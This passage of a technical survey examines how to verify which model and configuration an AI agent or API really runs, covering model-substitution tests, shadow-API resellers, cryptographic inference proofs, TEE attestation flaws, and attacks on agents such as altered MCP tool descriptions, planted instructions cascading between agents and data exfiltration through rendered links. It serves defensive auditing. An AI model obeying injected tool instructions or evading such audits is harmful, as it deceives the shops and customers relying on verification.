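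| Text classifier | Trains a program to recognise each model's style | Quantisation: accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing |
| Benchmarks | Compares test scores with known ones | Quantisation, which barely changes the scores; a provider that recognises test questions and sends them to the real model; an undisclosed temperature |
| Output comparison | Compares many answers with those of a trusted copy | Substitution in only a fifth of the requests |
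| Log probabilities | Compares the probabilities that the service reports for each piece of text with those of a trusted copy | A provider that doesn't report them |

Log probabilities gave the strongest signal because they respond to small changes in the weights. As of March 2025, Anthropic and several other providers did not report them. The comparison also requires a copy of the model, which outsiders can't get if the weights are secret.

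A newer test by Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, needs only the returned text and a copy of the model's weights. It deals with a problem that spoils many audits, which is that honest providers also use different temperatures, default prompts and other settings. The auditor feeds each answer through the copy and calculates how surprising it is:

> z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Here sₜ is how improbable token t is under the copy, Hₜ is the average value of sₜ expected under the copy, and σₜ² is the variance. The auditor adjusts the temperature until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. Answers that still score above 3 are suspicious. The auditor accuses the provider only if the batch contains more of these answers than simulated batches from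 16 to 19 honest configurations do.

With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that substituted 10% of its answers in 13 of 16 simulated cases. It wrongly flagged each of the 26 ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. Two older tests, set up to tolerate the same range of honest settings, caught no providers at the 10% substitution rate. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

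When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with long answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even if a quarter of the answers were substitutes. Services that used 4-bit weights passed on short answers. The test also flagged a service that openly added its own system prompt in 79% to 99% of audits. To get a meaningful result for an agent with a long prompt, an auditor would have to reproduce that prompt.

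Agents also have long conversations, and a reseller could switch models partway through one. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) shows that a model can pick up traces of another model's identity, and acknowledges that resellers could use this to hide a swap by making it later and keeping the claimed model's earlier text in the history. A test that compares replies to the same history detected 81% of swaps for closed models and at least 90% for models that the researchers ran locally.

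### Substitution in practice

The best measurements of substitution concern "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without documenting how they get access. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three resellers. They used LLMmap, a program that identifies a model by asking it a few carefully chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that LLMmap needs eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy.

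Eleven of the 24 services appeared to run a different model from the one they advertised. At two resellers, answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, and at two resellers, answers sold as coming from DeepSeek's reasoning model matched those of its non-reasoning model.

Some of the 11 cases may not be fraud. In four of them, the apparent model was larger or newer than the advertised one, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to provide. When Zhang and colleagues ran LLMmap on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the services running the advertised model and missed 5% of the substitutions, so a few of the 24 results could be wrong. The results also don't test the official services, because Zhang and colleagues used those as the standard.

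A model can also pass an identity test and still perform poorly. All three resellers passed the test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but through them the model scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The cause is unknown. It might be a different reasoning setting or shortened answers, and an identity test wouldn't necessarily detect either. Benchmarks, meanwhile, can fail to distinguish different models. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored within two percentage points of GPT-4o-mini on a science test, though it fell 11 points behind on competition mathematics.

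The refund shop can reasonably check a reseller by comparing the reseller's answers with those from the official service. This comparison can't reveal a change at the official service unless the shop has kept trustworthy answers from before the change.

### Replay with a trusted copy

An auditor with the model's weights could rerun the recorded requests and compare the answers, but exact comparison doesn't work between different systems. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several services with randomness turned off, and no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model. Answers can differ because computers round the results of arithmetic, and adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding. A tiny difference can then change one token and everything after it.

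Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, avoid the problem by checking one token at a time. The provider and the auditor agree on a seed, a number from which both generate the same random noise. For each possible token i, the model calculates a score ℓᵢ, and the sampling software adds noise gᵢ multiplied by the temperature T:

> zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The token with the highest zᵢ becomes the next token in the answer. The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer into the trusted copy at once, which is faster than generating the answer again. At each position, the auditor subtracts the z of the provider's token from the highest z. The difference is zero when the tokens match and small when rounding changes which token wins a near tie. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly.

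Once the seed is fixed, almost every token is determined in advance, so a provider has little freedom to cheat. This makes checking tokens against the seed stronger than checking the model's internal values. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text it liked, run the real model over it, and submit genuine internal values. Small changes are still difficult to detect when honest providers use different hardware. In one test with two types of graphics processor, the method had difficulty distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

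*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that a customer of a closed model never has the weights, the full hidden prompt and the seed, so replay suits open-weight models or an auditor to whom the provider gives access.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, whose certificates for agents came up earlier, uses replay as a spot check and calculates how much a successful series of checks can rule out. If a suspect model passes n independent checks, then at confidence 1 − α the share ε of requests on which it would fail is at most:

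> ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

If 50 checks all pass, we can say with 99% confidence that failures affect at most 8.9% of requests. With 200 checks, the limit falls to 2.3%. These limits assume that the test requests look like normal ones. A provider that recognises tests could pass all of them. Also, 200 checks would probably miss a hidden instruction that affects one request in a thousand.

The comparison in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* is also much weaker for ordinary prose than for code. It measures the share of matching characters, and a prose answer passes if 10% match. But answers from different providers' models match at 11.4% on average, so a substitute could often pass this measure. The full scheme therefore adds three other measures of similarity. If the verifier replays a closed model through the provider's own service, a provider that has substituted the model can use the substitute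 again.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A provider can also prove mathematically that a particular set of weights produced an answer. It first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each answer, it generates a proof that these weights, applied to this request, give this result. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly switches to another model to save money, which the customer would notice if each answer came with a proof.

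Until recently, this took too much computation to be practical for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across very different published systems. The figures aren't directly comparable, because some systems spread the work over thousands of tokens, but two results from November 2026 show how much the field has progressed.

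Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove the computation of 4,096 tokens by Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. Across the tests, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covered. The proof for 4,096 tokens would cost 6.4 cents at public prices, which the shop could afford for a disputed 100-dollar refund but perhaps not for every message. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It covers the entire answer, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped.

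Anthropic's FlashProve works on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Song estimates that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system needs to read the same text. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95 times. Solberg explains that FlashProve hides the weights, while Sable does not. A company that used Sable for a closed model would leak its weights after about 20,000 proofs. But FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, the most likely next one after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer to a looser standard, but neither setting checks random sampling.

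Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the rounding in normal inference is too irregular for an exact proof. The provider has to serve that version, or the proof won't cover the model the customer used. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, so the loss may be acceptable, but the provider would need to disclose it.

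Song's system, FlashProve-Next, runs inference normally and proves only a random sample of the work. The provider commits to the weights, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule, records intermediate values while the model runs, and later proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within normal rounding. Sampling reduces the work but weakens the guarantee: at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation or replace almost half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song argues that most real cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, would exceed these limits. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and a proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work. So far Song has tested the prototype mainly on small models, and a proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

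Audits can take far less computation if they accept weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and reveals only a few. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, while an older full proof system took 388 seconds. The method relies on the observation that different models tend to produce different internal values, and a single audit may miss cheating that repeated audits would catch.

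A proof also doesn't establish what the committed model is called or how it was trained. For an open-weight model, the marketplace can recompute Sable's commitment from a public copy of the weights. For a closed model, the marketplace can confirm that the provider is still using the weights it committed to, but has to accept the provider's name for them. Attestation inside the provider's own TEEs has the same limit but adds much less overhead. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput drop of under 3% with 64 simultaneous requests.

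### Tools that change after approval

One way a tool server can change what the refund agent does is by changing its tool descriptions. Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, description and inputs. The model reads the descriptions as part of its instructions. After the shop has approved the order lookup tool, the tool's supplier could add a line to the description telling the model to include the customer's address in every request. The platform would catch this when it next compared the tool list with the manifest.

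The supplier could also leave the description alone and change the program behind it. The new program might copy every order number to an advertiser, or return a false delivery status that makes the agent approve a refund. The description on the platform would be the same, and the reply would look normal.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes to tie an agent's certificate to everything it can do. For each tool i, the certificate covers an identifier, a version, a digest hᵢ and the permissions Pᵢ:

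> H_cert = SHA-256(canonical list of (identifierᵢ, versionᵢ, hᵢ, Pᵢ))

When the agent asks for access to something, the verifier recalculates the digest from the agent's current tools and refuses if it differs from the one in the certificate. A new tool therefore makes the certificate useless until a person or organisation approves the change. New messages in the conversation don't affect the digest. The verifier also checks the chain of signatures, whether the agent's rank permits the access, and whether anyone has revoked the certificate.

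The scheme responds to twelve kinds of attack, listed here with examples from the refund shop.

| Attack | Example | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent capability escalation | The agent gains a web browser from a plugin store and keeps its certificate | Digest of the tool list |
| Model substitution | Someone replaces the model with an altered version | TEE, replay or cryptographic proof |
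| Tool trojanization | The order lookup keeps its name and version but runs new code | Digest of the code |
| Phantom delegation | The agent gives a sub-agent more rights than it has | Rights can only shrink down the chain |
| Chain forgery | An impostor invents a chain of certificates | Signature check at every link |
| Depth overflow | Sub-agents keep creating further sub-agents | A limit that falls at each level |
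| Credential collusion | Two low-ranking agents combine their access to reach card data | Separate check of each agent |
| Evidence tampering | The shop edits a log after a dispute | Linked log signed by both sides |
| Blame shifting | Two agents each blame the other for a wrong refund | Log and replay |
| Knowledge poisoning | A tool returns a false refund policy | Log shows where it entered |
| Cascading hijack | A planted instruction passes from agent to agent | Log shows its path |
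| Exfiltration through display | A link in an answer leaks data when a browser shows it | Replay produces a clean answer |

In tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents, the scheme detected seven attack scenarios as they happened, with no false alarms. For the last three rows of the table, it only helps investigators afterwards. By then the refund agent may already have paid out money based on the false policy.

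The scheme's argument about TEEs concerns the first row. A program that looks for tools while running doesn't change when it finds one, so the launch measurement stays correct even after the agent gains a browser. The same applies to any proof that covers only the program's code. This is a good argument against relying on the launch measurement, but not against TEEs in general, because a checker inside the TEE can also report the current tool list.

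The proposed digest has to come from such a checker or from the platform, because if the agent's own software reports its current tools, a compromised agent can leave one out. For an open-source tool, the code digest hᵢ is the hash of the source code, but if the tool runs on its supplier's server, hᵢ doesn't show that the server uses that code. For a closed tool such as the payment company's, hᵢ covers only the public name, version and interface, so the company could rewrite the program without changing hᵢ.

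## Keeping an attestation current and tied to the right agent

An attestation describes one machine at one moment. A tool supplier can rewrite its program an hour after the shop approves it, and the refund agent's own configuration can change just as soon after a check. The relying party therefore needs to know how old the measurement is and whether the agent it is connected to is the one the platform measured.

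### From the check to the answer

Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". Suppose the platform compares the refund agent's configuration with its manifest once an hour, and the agent gives 40 answers a minute. If somebody changes the prompt at a random moment, the next check comes 30 minutes later on average, after about 1,200 answers. With checks T minutes apart and r answers a minute:

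> average number of answers before detection = r · T / 2

A mismatch shows only that the change came after the last good check, so the shop may have to review 2,400 answers, a full hour's worth.

If someone reverses a change before the next check, the platform won't detect it. An hourly check has a one-in-six chance of catching a ten-minute change made at a random time. An operator who knows the schedule can avoid detection by changing the configuration just after one check and restoring it just before the next. Checks at random times, still averaging one an hour, would catch a 59-minute change about 63% of the time. But a permanent change would go unnoticed for an average of 60 minutes instead of 30, because some gaps between checks would be long.

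Accepting old verdicts adds to the delay. If the marketplace accepts verdicts up to a day old, a change made just after the measurement could affect 57,600 answers. Sokolov treats whether a verdict is recent enough as a separate decision, which the relying party makes when it acts. The relying party can set a maximum age, tie the verdict to one exact action and accept it only once, so that a verdict for one refund can't support a second.

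The platform can also check at every change, or attach a report to every answer.

| Method | What it misses | Cost for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly check | Changes reversed within the hour | 24 checks a day |
| Check at every change | Changes by a route that the platform doesn't watch | A few checks a week, if the shop rarely updates |
| Report with every answer, using stored measurements | Changes since the platform took those measurements | 40 reports a minute, at about 0.2 seconds each in Omega |
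| Report with every answer, measuring everything again | Very little | 17 minutes of work for each minute of answers, at Omega's speed |

The last row shows why a report with each answer usually relies on older measurements, such as a model digest from that morning. The shop could combine the methods by running checks at every change and at random times, and getting a report for each refund. Registers that programs can extend but not overwrite also help, because they keep the entry for a change even after somebody undoes it.

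Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026) describes a service that runs AI models on users' messages inside confidential virtual machines. Meta makes a new report for each connection. It doesn't update the software on a running machine. It starts new machines with the new version, sends new traffic to them and shuts down the old ones, so a launch measurement stays correct for as long as the machine runs. Both versions answer users during the changeover, so a report from one machine doesn't show which version another is running. Likewise, if the refund agent ran in ten copies, a report from one would be no evidence about the other nine.

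### State that is meant to change

An agent that remembers customers or reads documents changes as it works. The platform can hash any text, but someone can check the digest only if they knew the correct one beforehand. Otherwise, the digest is just a log entry that later identifies what the agent read.

| Changing state | What the platform can compare with a reference value | What it can only log |
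|---|---|---|
| Memory | The notes the agent starts with | Notes it adds during its work |
| Retrieved documents | Documents from a fixed collection, such as the shop's refund policy | Customers' emails, web pages, replies from tools |
| Instructions the agent writes for itself | The program and rules that control where it may write | The instructions themselves |
| Automatic updates | Updates whose digest the publisher has announced | Updates on other companies' servers, if the supplier announces them |

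The platform can limit the damage from items in the right-hand column without judging their text. It could require a staff member to approve each instruction the agent writes for itself. The approved text would then have a reference value, and the platform could add it to the manifest. The platform could also record the digest of every note and document behind an answer, so that an investigator could find the refunds that relied on a false note or document.

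Meta avoids most of the memory problem by not storing conversations on its machines. Instead, the user's phone sends the whole history with each request. For the refund agent, this would create another risk, because a customer could insert a message in which staff approve a refund. The shop would have to sign each message to prevent that. Meta measures other changing data, including system prompts and a list of trending topics, and records each new version in a log run by the internet company Cloudflare. But it keeps the prompts and models private, so outsiders can see that a prompt changed but not how.

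If a relying party accepts only one root digest, every routine update breaks the match. It can accept a set of configurations instead. Let ℓᵢ be the digest of component i in the manifest's hash tree, and Sᵢ the set of approved digests for that component:

> accept if ℓᵢ ∈ Sᵢ for every i from 1 to 8

This rule permits every combination. With two approved models, three prompts and four versions of the joining code, the marketplace would accept 24 configurations, though an evaluator may have tested only five. A list of approved roots would exclude the untested ones but would need a new entry for each update.

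Old versions also have to be removed from the approved set, or an attacker could reinstall one with a known security hole. At Meta, approvals for the basic machine software expire after weeks and those for models after months. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours, but each list stays valid for 24 hours, so a machine that kept presenting an old list could run a withdrawn version for up to a day. Expiry dates only work if the clock can be trusted. Meta's machines keep time with a hardware counter that the host can't influence, compare that time with the time the phone sends, and use the later of the two.

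### Old reports presented as new

A nonce prevents replay only if the verifier compares the number in the report with the one it sent. Sokolov found that a verifier may leave out this step. The test used an open-source verifier from a project called Veraison and an emulated security chip. Sokolov sent it three reports:

- The verifier accepted a report with the expected measurements.
- It rejected one with a changed measurement.
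- It rejected one in which Sokolov had altered a single byte of the signed data.

The chip signed the verifier's nonce each time, but the verifier's unmodified reference scheme for such chips never compared the signed nonce with the one the verifier had sent. So an old report with a valid signature and the expected measurements could have passed as new.

Sokolov based the finding on the missing comparison and didn't test it by submitting an old report. The emulated chip matters little here because the fault was in the verifier's software. The scheme is a volunteer-maintained example, not a commercial service. Sokolov's remedy is to extract the nonce from the signed data, compare it with the number stored for that session and reject the report if they differ. If the verifier can't do this, the application that calls it should make the comparison itself or refuse the report.

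Other products have had similar faults. In one of its modes, Keylime, an open-source tool that monitors machines through their security chips, used the same nonce for every request. According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-6420*, an attacker with full control of a machine could collect 50 to 200 valid reports in advance, then tamper with the machine and send the stored reports one at a time. At one report every ten seconds or so, this would hide the tampering for about 8 to 33 minutes. In August 2026 the makers of Cocos AI, a system for confidential computing, disclosed that their verifier could accept an AMD report whose nonce field was empty or missing.

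### A genuine report from another machine

Suppose a customer is about to send card details to the refund agent, and an attacker controls a machine between them. The attacker receives the customer's nonce and passes it to the real agent. The real agent returns a correct, fresh report, which the attacker forwards to the customer. Every check succeeds, but the customer's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine, where the attacker can read the card details.

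This is a relay attack. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that the attacker can keep forwarding requests to the real service, so the customer still gets correct answers. The report in the earlier protocol covers the agent's answer but not the request, so an attacker could also change the order number in transit. A digest of the request, which Omega includes, would reveal the change but would not keep the card details secret.

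In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects a customer's connection from the intended machine to a substitute. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that this is dangerous only if the attacker can physically tamper with the substitute machine, and proposes that machines also prove which organisation they belong to.

Whether a relay works depends on how the report is tied to the connection. A TLS connection begins with a handshake:

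1. The client and server exchange random numbers and key material, from which both calculate the same secret.
2. The server sends its certificate and signs the messages so far with its private key.
3. Both sides confirm the exchange and derive the keys that will encrypt the application's data.

Several products put the attestation report inside the certificate in step 2. The report's free field must then contain something that ties the report to this connection.

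### The seven binding methods

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examined seven candidates for that field. A follow-up, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), lists which products use them.

| No. | What the free field contains | Where designers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The random number in the client's first TLS message | Meta's original design |
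| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | |
| 3 | A value calculated from the client's first message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | Nos. 2 and 3 together | |
| 6 | Nos. 2 and 4 together | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's updated design, sample code from the Confidential Computing Consortium |
| 7 | Nos. 2, 3 and 4 together | An early IETF draft |

They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test this property:

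If the client accepts a report that the attested server issued, the client's connection has the same secret as the connection in which the server issued the report.

In a relay attack, the customer shares one secret with the attacker, and the attacker shares another with the agent, so x and y differ. Sardar and colleagues tested the property at three levels and found all seven methods insecure. At level 1, x and y are the shared secret from step 1. At level 2, they are the key that protects the client's handshake messages, and at level 3, the key that protects its application data. If the property holds at one level, it also holds at the levels below it.

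The attacks differ in what the attacker needs. Against method 1, the attacker only has to forward the random number and the report. Against methods that include the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key to sign a separate handshake with the customer. A TEE is supposed to keep that key secret, but Sardar and colleagues argue that it can leak through a bug in the agent's code, or because somebody outside the TEE supplied it. It may also be guessable if the machine's random numbers are poor. They cite a fault that made some AMD processors return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, but they don't show that it exposed a key in any of these products.

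A stronger binding inside the handshake may not be possible. The keys for application data depend on all the handshake messages up to the server's last one, including the certificate. A report inside that certificate can't contain a key that depends on it. Sardar and colleagues propose a change to the server's signature that reaches level 2, but recommend attestation after the handshake instead. In simplified form, the report would then cover

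> b = H(d ‖ n ‖ e)

where d is the configuration's root digest, n is the nonce and e is a value that both ends calculate from the finished connection's keys. The agent's report would contain the e of its connection with the attacker. The customer would calculate a different e and reject the report.

### The vendors and the IETF

Sardar and colleagues reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. In March 2026 it entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel hardware.

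In Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina's *TLS and TEEs*, the Cocos AI team accepts that nothing tied its reports to the connection. The team adds that an attacker would need to both extract a key from the TEE and intercept network traffic, and that the measurements remain sound. It planned to adopt the level 2 repair and then explore attestation after the handshake.

The Confidential Computing Consortium responded by archiving its sample code in July, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory the same month. Privasys, a company whose software had the same weakness, published its advisories in early September and changed two of its projects to perform attestation after the handshake. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable, but OffSeq's entry on CVE-2026-100835 (2026), from later that month, lists only Contrast versions before 1.16.0 as affected.

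In Meta's October description, the machine still makes its report during the handshake, and the report covers the client's nonce and the server's public key, as in method 6. Meta also logs the identities of its authorised machines, which should make it harder to pass off a report from a machine elsewhere. A six-person team from the security company Trail of Bits (2025) had reviewed the service in February 2025. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the team missed the relay attack and used no formal methods.

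The severity scores need careful interpretation. Of the 14 published advisories that Sardar and colleagues list, three are entries for the same Cocos AI flaw in different catalogues, and another concerns Contrast's failure to detect some replaced container images. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by the competing vendor Anjuna, argues that the researchers broke one way of building the connection, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. That is fair, since a report made after the handshake can avoid the problem, but sound hardware elsewhere doesn't protect a customer who sends card details to the wrong machine.

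The IETF has a working group on this, SEAT, which according to Sardar (2026) is the first in the organisation's history with formal analysis in its charter. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn on 23 July 2026, and two proposals from the same month compete to replace it. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) puts attestation after the handshake. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) keeps it inside the handshake and adds later checks. Sardar, who has a stake in the first proposal, and colleagues object that the second still doesn't tie the report to a shared secret, and that later checks make the early one unnecessary. An early check does have the advantage that the client can finish it before any application data flows, whereas with a later check the client has to hold back its data until the report passes.

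Attestation after the handshake suits long connections better, because the marketplace can send a new nonce at any time and get a new report over the same connection. A report from the handshake describes the refund agent only as it was at the start, even if the connection stays open for days. One of the September advisories from Privasys concerns this gap between check and use.

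## What the relying party must trust

A report can be false even if it is fresh and comes over the right connection. The marketplace can rely on a statement that the refund agent has the approved configuration only if seven conditions hold. In the table, "software-only" means that an ordinary program on the platform compares the configurations and signs the result. "Hardware-backed" means that the comparison program runs in a TEE, which measures the program and signs the report.

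| What must hold | Software-only attestation | Hardware-backed attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest staff and sound control software | Anyone who can edit the checking program can cause a false statement | An edit changes the launch measurement, but staff still decide which machine answers and when |
| A safe signing key | The key is in the platform's own systems | Each chip has its own key, and the maker knows the key or the secret behind it |
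| A sound chip and an honest maker | The chip only has to run programs correctly | The chip must also isolate and measure correctly, and the maker must certify only genuine chips |
| No hostile physical access | Whoever can open the machine can usually change it | Memory encryption stops simple attacks, but the makers exclude stronger ones |
| A correct verifier | It checks a signature, a nonce and a root | It also checks certificates, firmware versions, launch measurements and logs |
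| Honest reference values | The root of the agent's configuration | The same root, and the launch measurement of the platform's software |
| Clean build tools | The tools that built the agent and the checker | The same tools, and those that built the system software inside the TEE |

With a TEE, the marketplace depends less on the platform's staff, but it has to trust a chip maker and use a verifier that can go wrong in more ways. Hardware does little to address the last two rows of the table.

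### Staff, control software and the signing key

Suppose a platform employee takes a bribe to hide a change to the refund agent's prompt. In a software-only system, the employee could edit the checker so that it always reports the approved root for this agent. The signed statement would look the same as a true one. A bug could have the same effect, for example if the checker read last week's deployment instead of today's.

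Outsiders seldom see such failures, and the known cases mostly involve the people who run agents. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own agents for money, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise cryptocurrency tokens. A platform can make bribery harder by requiring two employees to approve every change to the checker. Running the checker in a TEE makes it harder still, because editing the checker would change the launch measurement. Even with a TEE, the platform can delay or withhold a report.

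Anyone who steals the platform's signing key can sign false statements about any agent. In a similar attack on a login system in 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read email at more than twenty organisations, including US government departments. A US review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. A platform can keep its key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing the key. This prevents copying, but an intruder who controls the software that sends requests to the device can still get false statements signed.

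With TEEs, a thief who wants a signing key has to attack a chip instead of a company's network. But there are many chips, and a verifier that accepts any genuine one will also accept reports signed with a key that the thief extracted from a second-hand server. *TEE Anchor* notes that the chip maker knows each signing key or the secret from which the chip derives it, so a dishonest employee or an intruder there could also sign false reports. There is no public evidence that this has happened at Intel or AMD.

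### Flaws in the chip

A TEE is meant to protect its users from the platform. If the chip has a flaw that lets the platform falsify a measurement, the marketplace is trusting the platform again without knowing it.

Researchers demonstrated such flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP several times in 2026. In April, Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious host read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the secret behind the signing keys on one older generation of AMD server chips. In November, a team at ETH Zurich published Mior, an attack in which a malicious virtual machine presented the measurement of a harmless one. The attacker needs control of both the hypervisor and the server's firmware, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue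 Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). A platform controls both, which an outside hacker rarely would. The team tested one recent processor and suspects that two older generations are also affected.

AMD fixes flaws of this kind because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious host. A report includes the version of the chip's firmware, so a verifier can reject machines without the fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the lowest version that is safe from Fabricked for each processor family. For Mior, AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August and planned to give server makers a further update in December.

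Version checks help only once the maker knows about a flaw. ETH Zurich told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and the first fixes came out in late November. If someone else had found the flaw in the meantime, even a strict verifier would have accepted reports forged with it. Version checks also fail against an attacker who has the secret from which the signing keys are derived, because that attacker can sign a report with any version number.

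These flaws don't make software-only attestation worse, because anyone who relies on it already trusts the host. The Mior team says the same about ordinary virtual machines.

### Cheap physical attacks

Since 2025 researchers have published several attacks by people who can physically reach a server. The equipment is cheap.

| Attack | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Products affected |
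|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | Secrets from protected memory | Older servers, including those with Intel SGX |
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | Keys that sign attestation reports | Older servers with Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | Secret keys, in some cases those that sign attestation reports | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia's confidential GPUs |
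| DDRop (September 2026) | Under $200 | Control of a protected virtual machine on TDX, including its launch measurement | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |

eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* gives the costs of the first two. TEE.fail was a bigger problem for attestation because it worked on current servers. The researchers took some of the signing keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025), so those machines would have passed a firmware version check. The stolen keys also undermined Nvidia's attestation, so an attacker could run AI workloads without any TEE protection (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*).

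Unlike TEE.fail, which only read data, DDRop also changed it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first attack to change data on an up-to-date TDX system. By changing the launch measurement, an attacker could make their own virtual machine pass as a trusted one. The attacker needs control of the server's software but only brief physical access to the machine.

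The makers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier out-of-scope statement unchanged. This agrees with their technical documents, but a customer who hears that a TEE protects data "even from the cloud provider" may reasonably think this includes the provider's technicians. Although AMD excludes physical attacks, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers fixes for another flaw that requires physical access, as an extra layer of defence. According to *TEE Anchor*, the memory attacks are harder to fix because the remedy requires changes to the processor itself.

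If the refund shop ran its agent on a server in its own back office, a hardware report would therefore prove little to the marketplace, because the shop would have physical access to the machine and a motive to falsify the report. In a large data centre, the shop's staff have no physical access to the server. But the shop could still extract a key from a server of its own, use it to sign a false report and claim that the agent runs in the data centre.

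To prevent this, the organisation that houses a machine can vouch for it. AMD and Intel each have a scheme for this that works only with their own chips. In *TEE Anchor*, any organisation can sign the unique identifier of each chip it owns. The verifier then checks that the report came from a chip with a signed identifier, which takes about five milliseconds. A key from the shop's own server fails this check because it belongs to a different chip. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) instead links the TEE's report to a second report from a security chip that the cloud provider certifies. This is slower because the second report alone takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to figures quoted in *TEE Anchor*.

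All these schemes show who houses the machine, and the marketplace then has to trust that organisation's locks and staff. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a data centre can serve as a "disinterested" third party, because it would lose more in reputation and revenue by attacking its own servers than it could gain. This argument is convincing for a dispute about a 100-dollar refund, but weaker if an agent controls millions of dollars or if the data centre belongs to the operator.

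### The verifier, the reference values and the build tools

A faulty verifier accepts reports it should reject, as with the missing nonce comparison Sokolov found. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists a similar high-severity fault in Meta's attestation, which did not guarantee that a report was fresh.

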